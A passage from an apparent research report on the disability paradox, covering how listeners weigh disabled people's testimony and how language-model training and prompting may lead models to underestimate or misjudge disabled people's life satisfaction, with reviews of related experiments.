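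The second group's final answers come closest here to testing the effect of simply learning that patients report well. After people saw the patients' figures, their average moved toward those figures for all three states, but only the change for severe arthritis was statistically significant. Their average for severe arthritis was still 0.24 below the patients' value. They may nevertheless have believed what they learned, because a time trade-off asks for the participant's own preferences. Someone may fully believe that patients value severe arthritis at 0.66 and still be willing to give up more years to avoid it. To find out whether listeners believed the patients, a study would have to ask them to predict patients' ratings before and after hearing from the patients.

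As a human baseline, hearing patients' voices in a session of under an hour may close roughly a quarter to two fifths of a large gap, and possibly less. This estimate covers one disease and health-state utility, so it may not hold for life satisfaction or mood. Language models have read far more than three patients' accounts, so there is reason to expect more of them.

People can also overestimate adaptation. Peeters, Smith and colleagues found in two studies that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but later reported little improvement. A listener who learned only that disabled people adapt could make the same mistake.

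### Disbelief and admiration

Hoppe left Sarah's house feeling sorry for her and doubting that she was as happy as she said. Hoppe had gone there to study how people experience illness, and later attributed these reactions to having learned to think of disability as something terrible. Many listeners probably react similarly but think less about their reactions afterwards than Hoppe did.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one such reaction testimonial injustice. It occurs when a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice against a group she belongs to. Fricker's best-known example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves a truthful Black defendant. A listener who doubts a speaker because of misleading evidence that he had no reason to question is mistaken, but he hasn't done her this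 kind of injustice.

Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds (2019), in *The Harm of Ableism*, apply Fricker's idea to medicine and argue that prejudice about disability causes medical errors. Besides testimonial injustice, they discuss epistemic overconfidence, in which physicians rely too much on their own ideas about disability. A doctor can be overconfident without disbelieving anyone, because he may never ask. This might help explain how most physicians can rate disabled people's quality of life as low even though they regularly treat disabled patients. But the article is a conceptual argument supported by cases, so it doesn't show how common either problem is.

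A listener can also believe everything a disabled person says and learn nothing from it about disability. Hoppe discusses the "supercrip", a disabled person whom others admire for the courage and determination to overcome a disability. If a listener thinks Sarah is happy because she is exceptionally brave, he can go on thinking that life with multiple sclerosis is miserable for ordinary people, including himself. In an essay also called *The Disability Paradox*, Jeannette Cooperman admits to flinching at the sight of some disabled people, partly because "I am not sure I would have the same resilience."

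Statistics are harder to explain away like this, because a listener can see one contented person as exceptionally brave, but most people with a condition can't be exceptions. Cooperman writes that something in her relaxed when she learned about the disability paradox. Learning that disabled people tend to report good lives may therefore correct some listeners' beliefs more effectively than a moving personal story, even though it conveys nothing of what those lives are like.

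### Harriet McBryde Johnson and Peter Singer

Harriet McBryde Johnson was a lawyer in Charleston, South Carolina, who had a neuromuscular disease from birth and used a power wheelchair. In *Unspeakable Conversations*, published in the New York Times Magazine in 2003, she describes her exchanges with the philosopher Peter Singer, including a public discussion at Princeton. Singer thinks parents should in some cases be allowed to have a severely disabled newborn killed, partly because he believes disability makes a person worse off.

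Johnson disagreed, and her essay contains all three kinds of testimony. She reports that she enjoys her life. She explains that disabled people build satisfying lives within constraints nobody would choose, and that for people disabled from birth, the disability shapes who they are. She also describes what parts of her life are like, such as the sensual pleasure of speeding through Charleston's muggy streets in her wheelchair.

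When Johnson pressed Singer about whether disabled people are worse off, he gave the example of a disabled child on a beach watching other children play. Johnson had been such a child, and she wrote him a detailed account of how she had enjoyed herself on the beach without standing, walking or running. Singer had pictured the one activity the child couldn't join in, the error that the focusing illusion predicts. Johnson's reply was about as direct a correction as testimony can offer, but Singer didn't give up his position on newborns.

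By her own account, Singer was courteous and took her arguments seriously. He could accept that she was happy and still think that disability usually makes life worse, or that parents should be free to decide before anyone knows how a child's life will go. The second view depends on his ethics of killing, which a report about quality of life can't refute by itself.

Fricker's idea fits the strangers in Johnson's essay better. Some told her they admired her for being out in public, and others said they would kill themselves if they had to live like her. She used to explain that she enjoyed her life, but she found this tedious and largely stopped. If other disabled people react the same way, repeated disbelief reduces the testimony anyone can learn from.

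Johnson also claimed more than her own experience could support when she told Singer that the presence or absence of a disability doesn't predict quality of life. Most studies find that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower on average. Singer's imaginary child wasn't evidence about averages either, so both of them needed survey data to settle that part of the disagreement.

### When it is reasonable to hold back

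A listener who moves only partway toward the view of the first disabled person he meets may be responding correctly. Suppose he thinks people with some condition rate their lives at 4 on average, though he could easily be wrong by 2 points either way. He also thinks individuals differ from the average by about 2 points. If one randomly chosen person tells him that her life is an 8, he should move halfway, to 6. If nine such people give an average of 7, he should move nine tenths of the way from 4 to 7.

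The people a listener hears from usually aren't a random sample. Johnson was a successful lawyer and a practiced advocate. The arthritis recordings came from a website meant to support patients, and McTaggart Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favored encouraging stories. A listener who knows about response shift has another reason to be somewhat cautious about cheerful ratings.

The suspicion that disabled people put on a brave face has some basis. The woman with arthritis who hid her symptoms from family and friends recalls that "you put a front on", and that her mother was shocked to find out how bad things were. But she told the interviewer about her symptoms quite freely, so her account gives more reason to doubt what disabled people tell family and friends than what they say in a confidential survey.

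Disabled people sometimes doubt one another too. Cooperman's essay is about Chris Lynch, a filmmaker in Northern Ireland with brittle bone disease, whose life didn't fit the disability paradox. He had been through a long depression and lived in fear of breaking his leg in the shower. For a documentary, he interviewed a married couple who both used wheelchairs after accidents and seemed very happy with their baby son. He later said he suspected they "weren't being completely truthful". His doubt can't have come from ignorance of disability in general, but he had no more access to the couple's feelings than anyone else. He may have misjudged their lives, as nondisabled people can, but in his case by assuming that they felt the way his did.

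One way to tell caution from prejudice is to check whether the listener applies the same standard to every report. Lynch's account of his unhappiness is also one person's report, and he chose to make a film about it. Someone who accepts his account as the truth about disability but wants proof that the couple are happy trusts testimony only when it confirms what they already believed. The same is true of someone who discounts a wheelchair user's rating of 8 out of 10 because people like to seem cheerful, but takes a nondisabled neighbor's 8 at face value.

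## How training on conflicting text could yield either view

Someone who hears a disabled stranger describe a happy life can ask how typical that life is. Pretraining has no step for asking this, so when disabled people's accounts and outsiders' accounts disagree, which of them a language model's answers end up closer to depends on what training rewards.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Suppose the training text contains many passages that begin "Her quality of life since the injury is" and continue with either "low" or "high". Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called the loss. For each passage, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave "low" a probability of 90 percent gets a small loss if the next word is "low" and a large one if it is "high".

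The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 77.5 percent of the passages continue with "low" and the model has no other clues, its best probability for "low" is 77.5 percent, which gives an average loss of 0.53. A model that gave "low" only 35 percent, perhaps because that is closer to what disabled people report, would have an average loss of 0.91, and further training would push its probability back toward 77.5 percent. Training therefore teaches the model to predict what people write, even when they are wrong.

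But the text usually contains other clues. The same sentence is more likely to end in "high" on a forum for wheelchair users than in a charity appeal, and vocabulary, spelling and layout all help indicate who is writing. A model that uses these clues predicts both kinds of text better, so training favors learning both views and when each tends to appear.

### A mixture of authors

The resulting answer can be written as a mixture over kinds of author:

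P(answer | prompt) = sum over authors of P(author | prompt) × P(answer | author, prompt)

The first factor is the probability that a given kind of author wrote the prompt and would write what follows. The second is the probability that this kind of author would give the answer. The formula describes a model that has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, and a real model might not calculate the two factors separately.

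An example with invented figures shows how much the first factor can matter. In the example, outsiders write that quality of life with some condition is low 80 percent of the time, and insiders do so 30 percent of the time. If outsiders wrote 95 percent of the relevant text and the prompt gives no clue about the author, the model's probability of answering "low" is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 77.5 percent. If the wording of the prompt makes an insider 90 percent likely, the same model, with no further training, answers "low" with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 35 percent.

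By Bayes' rule, wording raises the probability that the writer is an insider from 5 to 90 percent only if it is 171 times as common in insiders' text as in outsiders'. A phrase such as "since I started using a chair" could easily exceed that ratio, because outsiders almost never write it. A neutral question such as "What is life with paraplegia like?" falls far short of it, and most users who want to know will ask something like that.

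Adding testimony to the training text has little effect in this example. Doubling the insiders' share from 5 to 10 percent lowers the unprompted probability of "low" from 77.5 to 75 percent, and insiders would have to write 60 percent of the text to lower it to 50 percent. This is because training adds insiders' statements to the mix without treating them as corrections to what outsiders wrote. At 77.5 percent, a model that always gives its most likely answer would say "low" every time, so a user might never see the minority view even though the model had learned it fully.

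Some evidence suggests that models store competing answers like this. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, trained a small model on equations from made-up authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and some authors mostly used the true meanings and others the false ones. Simple classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity just before it answered, with at least 79 percent accuracy, whichever kind of author the equation came from. They were less than 50 percent accurate for the answers to unrelated operations. The model seemed to compute both answers and then give the one that suited the author. Each equation named its author, though, whereas a model processing ordinary text has to infer what kind of author wrote it.

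### Why volume might win

Joshi and colleagues describe a "classic view" in which a model tends to repeat the most frequent statement in its training text, whether or not it is true. Krestnikov (2026) tested something close to this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on math problems with both correct and incorrect solutions.

The result depended on whether the errors followed a pattern. When half the solutions were correct and each wrong one contained a random error, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the correct solutions 59 percent of the probability, a modest preference. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, this preference disappeared, and it did not return in models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The model then tended to favor whichever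 answer was more frequent. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, it ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72 percent of pairs, and when 80 percent did, it ranked the false answer higher in 90 percent of pairs.

Outsiders' predictions about disability look more like a consistent false rule than like random errors. People who imagine paraplegia mostly err in the same direction, and for similar reasons, so their mistakes don't cancel out. On this evidence, training wouldn't remove the error, and a model would favor whichever view appears in more of its text. But Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger, and in one case the models slightly favored the correct answers over a consistent false rule, for reasons that remain unclear.

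The experiments also showed that when errors take many forms, the correct answer can be more likely than any single wrong one simply because the wrong answers divide their share of the probability, as similar candidates split a vote. With disability, the same effect could work against insiders. Outsiders tend to repeat a few phrases about tragedy and courage, while insiders write about their lives in many different ways, so an outsider's phrase could be the most likely answer even where insiders wrote most of the text.

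### Why reliable sources might win

The amount of text expressing each view would matter less if models learned more from some sources than from others. The best early evidence that they can comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on definitions, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on question-answer pairs about the aliases, such as one whose answer is that xyz was a queen.

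Every definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as the names of two sources. Definitions from the first source always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions from the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any matching questions and answers. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the source that had been reliable. It had learned to link each source's name with whether that source's statements helped to predict other text, although nothing in the training explicitly labelled either source as reliable.

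The effect was small but grew with model size. But in one test, the model did even better with definitions from a third source it had never seen before, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. The experiments all used artificial data, so they show that training can produce something like trust in a source, but not that training on real internet text does so.

A source counts as reliable in this experiment if it agrees with the rest of the text, even if it is wrong. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that style also affects which source a model favors. They trained models on conflicting biographies of invented people, with one version written like a newspaper article, for example, and the other like a social media post. The models they tested favored the newspaper version in 57 to 77 percent of test statements. They also favored scientific reports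 over novels and correct spelling over poor spelling.

Li and colleagues suspected that the models had learned in pretraining that formal text tends to agree with other text. To test this, they added biographies that supported one version or the other. The preference for newspapers disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and it reversed when the novels had nine times as much. If this holds more widely, the volume of text behind a claim partly determines which sources a model treats as reliable, because it favors sources that agree with the majority. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could therefore look reliable to a model.

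This helps insiders' testimony less than one might hope. Much of it appears in blogs, memoirs and forum posts, which are closer to the styles whose claims models were less likely to adopt in these experiments. Other text also can't easily confirm it. If one document claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, thousands of others about trains, hotels and maps contradict it. But little text besides wheelchair users' own testimony could contradict a claim that life in a wheelchair is unbearable.

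Survey research is the main exception. The studies that found the gap appear in journals, textbooks and news reports, which are probably in the training text of most large models. The studies report insiders' answers as numbers, in the formal style that models seem to favor, and their findings agree reasonably well. A model might therefore learn the correction more easily from a few hundred pages about surveys than from a much larger amount of testimony. But a model that favors this style would also favor medical writing that describes disability purely as loss.

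A source can also be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. A surgeon may know exactly how a spinal injury affects the bladder and still be badly wrong about how satisfied her patients will be in ten years. *Learn2Discern*, a test of how models judge news sites, doesn't measure this difference because it scores the reliability of whole sources. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) addresses this by giving invented informants identical track records and varying the kind of claim the model must use those records to judge. A model that had learned only that doctors are usually right would also trust the surgeon's predictions about her patients' satisfaction.

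### How finished models weigh sources in a prompt

Most recent research tests an already trained model by putting conflicting sources in the prompt. This gives only indirect evidence about training, but it applies directly when a user pastes in a hospital leaflet together with a patient's account.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's claim appeared twice, with no new source behind it, every model preferred it to the government's, an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Naming a second user who agreed, without repeating the claim, shifted the answers by only about 6 points. Because the models responded much more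 to repeated text than to independent support, a few good witnesses may not outweigh a common cliché.

Ranking sources is also a problem here. Schuster and colleagues point out that members of marginalized groups can be more credible than institutions on some matters. Quality of life with a disability is one example, since an institution may be repeating outsiders' assumptions.

Newer models don't seem to have overcome this weakness. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at accounting for a source's reliability. How far models changed their answers had almost no correlation with the source's reliability (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation) or its popularity (0.07).

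Stating a source's reliability in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor. The models shifted toward the hinted answer even when the prompt described the predictor as right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, or as never right. A hint from a predictor that is never right should make the hinted answer less likely.

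*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, suggests that one cause is models' lack of practice in comparing documents, since they rarely see several on the same subject side by side in training. It mentions training models on documents labeled with their web domain or another identifier as a possible remedy. Such labels would make it easier for a model to learn which sites carry disabled people's own accounts, though it would still have to learn when to rely on those accounts.

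### Rebuttals that repeat the claim

Disabled writers often state the outsiders' view in order to reject it. One example is the wheelchair user who quoted a description of being "imprisoned in a body". A human reader can tell that the writer disagrees, but training may preserve the quotation better than the disagreement.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that training a model further on documents that flag a claim as false can lead it to treat the claim as true. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 meters. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, models trained on the flagged documents predicted that he would beat a good amateur sprinter "by a massive margin". The effect persisted when the documents came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website.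 Adding specific corrections, including the real winner's name, lowered the rate at which models affirmed the false claims, but only to 39.9 percent.

Fiction might have a similar effect. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that models trained on documents marked as fictional still adopt the documents' main claims, and proposes an add-on that edits the training updates to prevent this. Novels and films in which a newly paralyzed character wants to die could therefore influence a model's answers about real people.

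*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models could easily identify documents with warnings as false when asked, but training on those documents still changed the models' answers. The warnings weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. Most people find it plausible that paralysis makes people miserable, so a warning attached to that claim might have very little effect.

These experiments probably exaggerate what happens in pretraining. They train a finished model intensively on a few claims, whereas a rebuttal in pretraining text appears among a great deal of other writing, some of which supports it. But the experiments are evidence against assuming that each essay by a disabled person moves a model toward the essay's conclusion. An essay that spends three paragraphs describing a stereotype and one rejecting it could even move the model toward the stereotype.

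### Stating the finding and using it

A model may explain the disability paradox well and still fail to apply it when judging a case. It can explain the paradox just by continuing a kind of text that appeared many times in its training data, but estimating how satisfied a particular 40-year-old with paraplegia is likely to be requires applying a finding that the question doesn't mention.

The mixture formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a third kind of author, researchers on the paradox, write "low" only 10 percent of the time. If a question names the paradox, the author might be 95 percent likely to be a researcher and 5 percent likely to be an outsider, which gives "low" a probability of 13.5 percent. If the prompt is a clinical case summary, the author might be 90 percent likely to be an outsider, 8 percent an insider and 2 percent a researcher. The probability of "low" is then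 74.6 percent, although the model has learned the same information in both cases.

Word order in the training text could add to the problem. In the experiments with aliases, the effect of reliability depended on the name's position in the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". An article on the paradox typically gives its name first and then the finding about satisfaction. A case summary starts with the patient and may never mention the name that would prompt the model to recall the finding.

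Several studies have found similar splits on other subjects. Schuster and colleagues also asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to its behavior. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that models in simulated tasks can act on false notices that they rate as untrustworthy.

Models can make better use of a finding when it is in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models fabricated papers linking life satisfaction to absurd factors, such as having a dinosaur companion. Three changed their predictions to match and extended the pattern to related situations the papers hadn't covered. Putting real findings in the prompt also improved predictions for countries poorly represented in the training text, though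 a large gap remained. Without findings in the prompt, the models overstated how much poor health lowers life satisfaction.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering might state the finding that outsiders tend to underestimate disabled people's satisfaction with their lives. It would then predict its answer from text that includes the finding, which has much the same effect as putting the finding in the prompt. This would help only if the finding came up in the reasoning.

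Researchers therefore need to test a model's ability to explain the paradox and its ability to judge a case in separate conversations. If the explanation comes first in the same conversation, it may improve the judgment and hide the fault they are looking for. *Beyond Belief* gives some reason to expect this, since asking models to rate a notice's credibility changed whether they acted on it. A doctor might also get a better judgment from a model by asking about the research before asking about the patient.

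### What insiders post and how models are taught to sound

The figures so far don't account for the possibility that insiders write about their lives differently from how they would describe them in a survey. Surveys include people with nothing particular to report, whereas people often post because a lift is broken or an agency has cut their benefits.

Suppose that only 30 percent of insiders would tell a survey that their quality of life is low, but 60 percent of their posts give that impression. A prompt that makes an insider 90 percent likely then produces "low" 62 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. The model would reproduce insiders' writing faithfully but give a wrong estimate of their satisfaction. Prompting it to write as a disabled person wouldn't correct the estimate, nor would training it on more posts of the same kind.

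Post-training adds a second difficulty because it can change a model's tone without changing its estimates. Raters can easily tell whether an answer sounds respectful, but they usually don't know whether the average satisfaction of people with paraplegia is nearer 4 or 7. Their ratings will therefore do more to remove words like "tragic" from the model's answers than to correct its estimates.

*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites a résumé study that found a split of this kind. ChatGPT compared two résumés, identical except that one included content about disability. It often made overly positive remarks about the candidate whose résumé included that content while subtly playing down their experience. A model could also write warmly about disabled people's resilience, then give the same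 estimate of their quality of life that outsiders would guess.

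## What models predict about satisfaction in poor health and disability

If a model estimates that people with paraplegia rate their lives at 5.5 out of 10, its answer may lie somewhere between the outsiders' figure and the insiders'. A simple index can show where. Call the model's estimate M, the average outsider prediction O and the average insider report I. The insider share is then

(M − O) / (I − O)

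This report introduces the insider share index, which is not an established measure. If people with paraplegia rate their lives at 7 on average and outsiders predict 4, a model that answers 5.5 has an insider share of 0.5. An answer of 4 scores 0 and an answer of 7 scores 1. An answer of 8 scores 1.33 because the model predicts higher satisfaction than people with paraplegia report. The formula also works for conditions such as pain, which insiders rate worse than outsiders do.

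For comparison, the human listeners in the arthritis experiment by McTaggart Cowan and colleagues have an insider share of 0.41, or 0.27 on the stricter comparison between groups. Both figures use the listeners' valuation of severe arthritis after hearing the recordings in place of M.

The same experiment shows that the insider share is unreliable when patients and the public give similar valuations. For moderate arthritis, their valuations differed by only 0.09, so two groups of listeners whose valuations were 0.04 apart have very different shares, 0.22 and 0.67. For mild arthritis, patients and the public agreed, so the share is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The insider share is worth calculating only when the gap between patients and the public is several times larger than the uncertainty in their two averages.

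A model can also get a high share by luck. One that answers 7 to every question about life satisfaction would score 1 for paraplegia in the example above, even though its answer doesn't depend on the condition. Including conditions in which insiders report low satisfaction, such as depression, would help detect such a model.

All three numbers must come from the same question, answered on the same scale. None of the four studies described below collected all three for a disability, so none provides an insider share. They show some of the errors that such a test would need to detect.

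### The predicted cost of poor health

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the preprint with the imaginary dinosaur companions. It compared models' predictions of life satisfaction with the answers of 64,000 people in the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The researchers turned each person's other answers into a short profile that included age, income, job, health and sense of freedom, then asked a model how satisfied the person was with life, from 0 to 10. The four models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which newer models have since overtaken.

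On average, GPT's and Llama's predictions missed the person's real answer by 1.57 points, and Gemma's missed by 1.80. Linear regression missed by 1.37, but it had an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the real answers of 80 percent of the sample and gave the language models none of them. An error of 1.80 is still poor, because guessing the survey average of 7 for everybody would do about as well if the answers roughly follow a bell curve. The largest errors were for people who rated their lives at 4 or below.

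To see what drove the predictions, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran the same regression on the real answers and on each model's predictions. People who called their health poor were less satisfied than otherwise similar people who called it very good. The models predicted this difference but overestimated it.

The researchers show the size of this excess only in a chart. Part of the excess could come from the prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, while the survey used one from 1 to 10. Stretching nine steps into ten makes every difference about 11 percent larger, even for a model that judges the effect of health perfectly. The mismatch can't explain the models' errors in general, because it should also have inflated the effects of income and perceived freedom, which the models understated.

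The models overestimated how much poor health lowers satisfaction, as people without lung disease did in Lacey and colleagues' survey when they predicted about three times the actual loss from the disease. But the models also exaggerated the effects of unemployment and education, so the error may not be specific to illness. Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models give too much weight to whatever is prominent in writing about a good life. That explanation fits education better than income, which people often write about but whose effect the models underestimated.

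Self-rated health also differs from disability. This study's profiles didn't mention disability, so the stroke survivors who told Mavaddat and colleagues that their health was good would have appeared as people in good health. A model could predict their satisfaction accurately from such profiles but get it badly wrong if the profiles also mentioned their trouble walking.

Someone who calls her health poor is giving her own judgment of it, and if she is unhappy, she may rate both her health and her life lower. Her health rating may therefore partly reflect her mood. A diagnosis of paraplegia doesn't include the person's own judgment of her health, so a model has to infer it. The study is therefore evidence that these models overestimated the loss of satisfaction among people who feel unwell. It doesn't show whether their error would be larger or smaller for paraplegia, blindness or deafness.

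Newer models may do better. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six of them on profiles of 93,901 people from the same survey. It doesn't settle the question, because its list of the answers used in the profiles doesn't include self-rated health and it reports no health effects.

### Predictions that vary too little

Real people's ratings differ from one another far more than the models' predictions do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the following figures in their preprint.

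| Source of ratings | Average life satisfaction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The newer models' predictions also varied less than the real answers. Powdthavee found that, among people at the same income level, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 in the real answers and between 0.86 and 1.64 in the models' predictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest, with 24 percent less variation than the real answers. The other five, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had 53 to 60 percent less.

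Some of this reduced variation is expected, because even good predictions vary less than real answers. Two people with identical profiles can differ greatly in satisfaction, perhaps because one has just fallen in love and the other has just lost a parent, but the best single guess for both is the average for people like them. Powdthavee found that regressions fitted to the real answers also reduced the variation. Low variation alone therefore doesn't show that a model is wrong about averages.

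Predicting scores too close to the middle matters more when someone uses the predictions to estimate how many people are doing badly. In Hashmi and colleagues' Australian study, for example, most people had health scores that stayed either high or low. A model that put everyone near the middle could get the average right but describe few people accurately. Powdthavee's results suggest that this is a risk. The models broadly identified the income levels at which ratings of 3 or below were more common, but they often got the frequency of those ratings wrong.

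A model whose predictions vary little is also more likely to get a high insider share by chance. If its predictions cluster around 7, they will be close to the insiders' average for any condition where that average is about 7.

Asking the same model many times doesn't solve the problem, because its answers tend to reflect one stereotype more than a range of people. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) told four models to act as a person living in the United States and fill in a 13-question survey, 200 times per model in separate conversations. Gemma 3 27B produced seven different sets of answers, GPT-4o mini produced ten, and OLMo 2, the most varied, produced 75. The typical imaginary respondent was a white professional in their early thirties with a degree and no disability, and none of the respondents had low life satisfaction.

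### Ratings given as a disabled person

Bombieri and Rospocher also tested disability directly by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it was a person with a disability. Without that sentence, average life satisfaction was between 7.4 and 8.06 out of 10, depending on the model, well above the 5.96 in the survey of Americans they used for comparison. With the sentence, ratings were lower in all four models. Gemma 3 showed the starkest drop, from an average of 7.4 to 4.3.

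An average of 4.3 is very low compared with what disabled people report. Even in the Korean survey of disabled adults, where reported happiness was rather low, the average must have been at least about 4.5. That minimum comes from counting every answer of 7 or more as 7, every answer from 4 to 6 as 4, and every lower answer as 0. The survey was done in a different country and asked about happiness, not life satisfaction, but it makes 4.3 hard to defend as an estimate for disabled people in general.

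The drop is also suspiciously large. Gemma 3's average fell by 3.1 points, while the largest fall in the two national panels would be about 2.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.

The other models are harder to judge because their ratings for people in general were high. Suppose disabled Americans rate their lives at 5.5 on average and everyone else rates theirs at 6. A model that gave 8 for people in general and 6 for disabled people would overestimate disabled people's ratings by only half a point but make the difference between the groups four times too large. An insider share calculated from the model's estimate of 6 could still look excellent. Researchers should therefore also compare the loss a model predicts with the loss that outsiders predict and the loss that surveys find.

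The personas (the imaginary people the models described) differed in other ways that could have lowered the ratings. Those with a disability were older and less educated, earned less, often worked fewer hours and were more likely to be divorced. Satisfaction was also the last question on the form, just after the question about disability. A model that answers in order predicts the satisfaction rating from text that already includes the divorce, the low pay and the disability. Bombieri and Rospocher suspect that the divorces reflect popular narratives more than facts. Research is mixed on whether couples affected by disability separate more often.

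Powdthavee used a method that could separate the effect of disability from the effects of these other traits. For each of 2,000 survey respondents, he gave Claude Sonnet 5 ten profiles that were identical except for income. Each step up the ten-step income scale raised predicted satisfaction by 0.15 points. A researcher could test disability the same way by adding a sentence about using a wheelchair to a profile and changing nothing else. The drop in predicted satisfaction would be the model's estimate of disability's effect when income, work and marriage stay the same.

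The sentence that Bombieri and Rospocher used also gave the models little information. It could describe a man with mild hearing loss or a woman with severe depression, whose correct ratings would differ greatly. On the mixture account of training, telling a model that it is disabled should make an insider's answer more likely. But disabled people rarely introduce themselves as "a person with a disability", which sounds more like an official form, so the phrase may be only weak evidence that the writer is an insider.

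### Correcting a prediction with evidence

If a model's estimate is too low, a user could tell it what the research found. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiments suggest that this helps, but that the model can also extend the correction to cases where it doesn't apply.

The fabricated papers made absurd claims in pairs, with one thing, such as listening to unicorn voices, raising life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowering it by as much. For related situations that the papers hadn't covered, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet, the satisfaction predicted by GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually from higher to lower as the situations got closer in meaning to the second thing. This pattern reversed when the papers made the opposite claims and disappeared when they were about unrelated inventions. Claude's predictions moved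 in the same direction as the other models', but not by enough to distinguish from chance.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similarity of language and not on conceptual understanding. That seems too strong, because there are no facts about unicorns and dragons to reason from. A person who had read the papers might also guess that a dragon is more like a dinosaur than like a unicorn's voice. The experiment does show that similarity affects how far the models generalize a finding, which would be a problem with real conditions. Paraplegia and chronic pain often appear in the same kinds of text, but outsiders underestimate how satisfied people with paraplegia are and overestimate how satisfied people with chronic pain are. If a prompt told a model that people with paraplegia are more satisfied than expected, the model might also predict higher satisfaction for people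 with chronic pain. The arthritis recordings misled the public about mild arthritis in a similar way.

The test with a real finding was about life satisfaction in different countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as Americans or more so, although their real answers were much lower. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that average life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries was usually lower than in most other regions. Predictions for all four countries then fell below those for the United States, other things being equal, but were still too high. Predictions for countries in Latin America and elsewhere also changed, even though the sentence didn't mention them.

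The sentence gave Claude the direction of the correction but not its size, so it isn't surprising that Claude corrected only partly. A doctor who tells a model that disabled people are usually more satisfied than others assume gives it the same kind of hint. Stating the actual average would probably work better, but then an insider share near 1 would show only that the model had used the average in the prompt. A harder test would give a model the finding for paraplegia, then ask about blindness, where its estimate should probably rise, and about chronic pain, where it shouldn't.

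### Agreement with the general public

A model's success at predicting what people in general prefer can be a poor sign when the question is about disability. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote short fictional life stories, each describing a person's work, family, interests, income and death. They showed pairs of stories to 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, and to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked which life each would prefer for themselves.

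GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. It agreed with a given person about two thirds of the time, while two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61 percent of the time. One reason is that people's choices are noisy. When they saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 percent of the time. After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people truly preferred in 86 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned first.

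The stories varied only slightly in health. Some included a sentence or clause indicating that the main character had been healthy before their final illness, for example that she was seldom ill or that he kept fit by mountain biking. This had no clear effect on people's choices, but it made GPT-5.4 more likely to choose a story, and the estimated effect was about four times as large as the one for people. The model may overrate health, but the estimate for people is so uncertain that the true effect on them could be zero or several times larger than estimated. None of the randomized details concerned living with a disability.

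Suppose the researchers had included characters with paraplegia. Nearly all of the respondents would have been outsiders who had never lived with it, so a model that always chose as the majority did would have reproduced those outsiders' preferences. The model would look highly accurate on this study's measure, but its insider share would be close to 0 if people with paraplegia chose differently.

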